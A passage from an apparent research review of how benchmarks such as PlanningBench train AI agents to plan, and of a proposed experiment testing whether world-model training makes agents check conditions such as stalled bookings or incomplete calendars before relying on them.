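Training can also target the plan itself. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generates planning problems of more than 30 types, including staff rotas, delivery routes and emergency responses. Each problem comes with a checklist of requirements that a correct plan must meet. A generator writes a problem and another model tries to solve it. If that model succeeds, the generator writes a harder version.

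Reinforcement learning on these problems improved models' results on two travel-planning benchmarks not used in training, and on more general tests of following instructions. Zhao and colleagues found that training was steadier when a problem had a clearly defined best answer, probably because a merely acceptable plan can earn a reward for many reasons.

Unlike the reward in Bench2Robust, a checklist can give credit for recognizing that a problem has no solution, which some of the harder problems require. But the prompt contains everything the planner needs, so a model can learn to respect a stated limit on working hours without having to ask whether the staff list is up to date. In the *Agent Planning Benchmark*, models were already better at noticing contradictions in a request than at noticing missing information, and PlanningBench mainly trains them to notice contradictions.

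### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether world-model training reduces hidden assumptions. An experiment that did could use a set of office tasks in which bookings sometimes stall, calendars are sometimes incomplete and people sometimes decline. Researchers would train copies of one model to predict the results of actions, with the same number of examples for each copy:

- one would learn only from runs in which everything worked
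- one would learn from runs with failures at their true rate
- one would see the same runs as the second but earn rewards only for the format of its predictions, as in the RWML control

All the copies would then receive the same training on which actions to take, without any demonstrations of recovery. Otherwise, a copy might do better because it had been trained on examples of recovery rather than because of its predictions.

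An evaluator would then test every copy with the paired runs described earlier, including some types of faults that no copy had encountered. The evaluator would mainly measure how often each copy checks a condition before relying on it, and how often it does so unnecessarily.

If smooth practice reinforces the habit, the first copy should check less often than the untrained model. The second copy might correctly predict that one booking in five will stall and still send the invitations without checking. It would then have the knowledge but fail to use it, as GPT-5.4 did with the raw chicken, and better predictions alone would not fix its plans.
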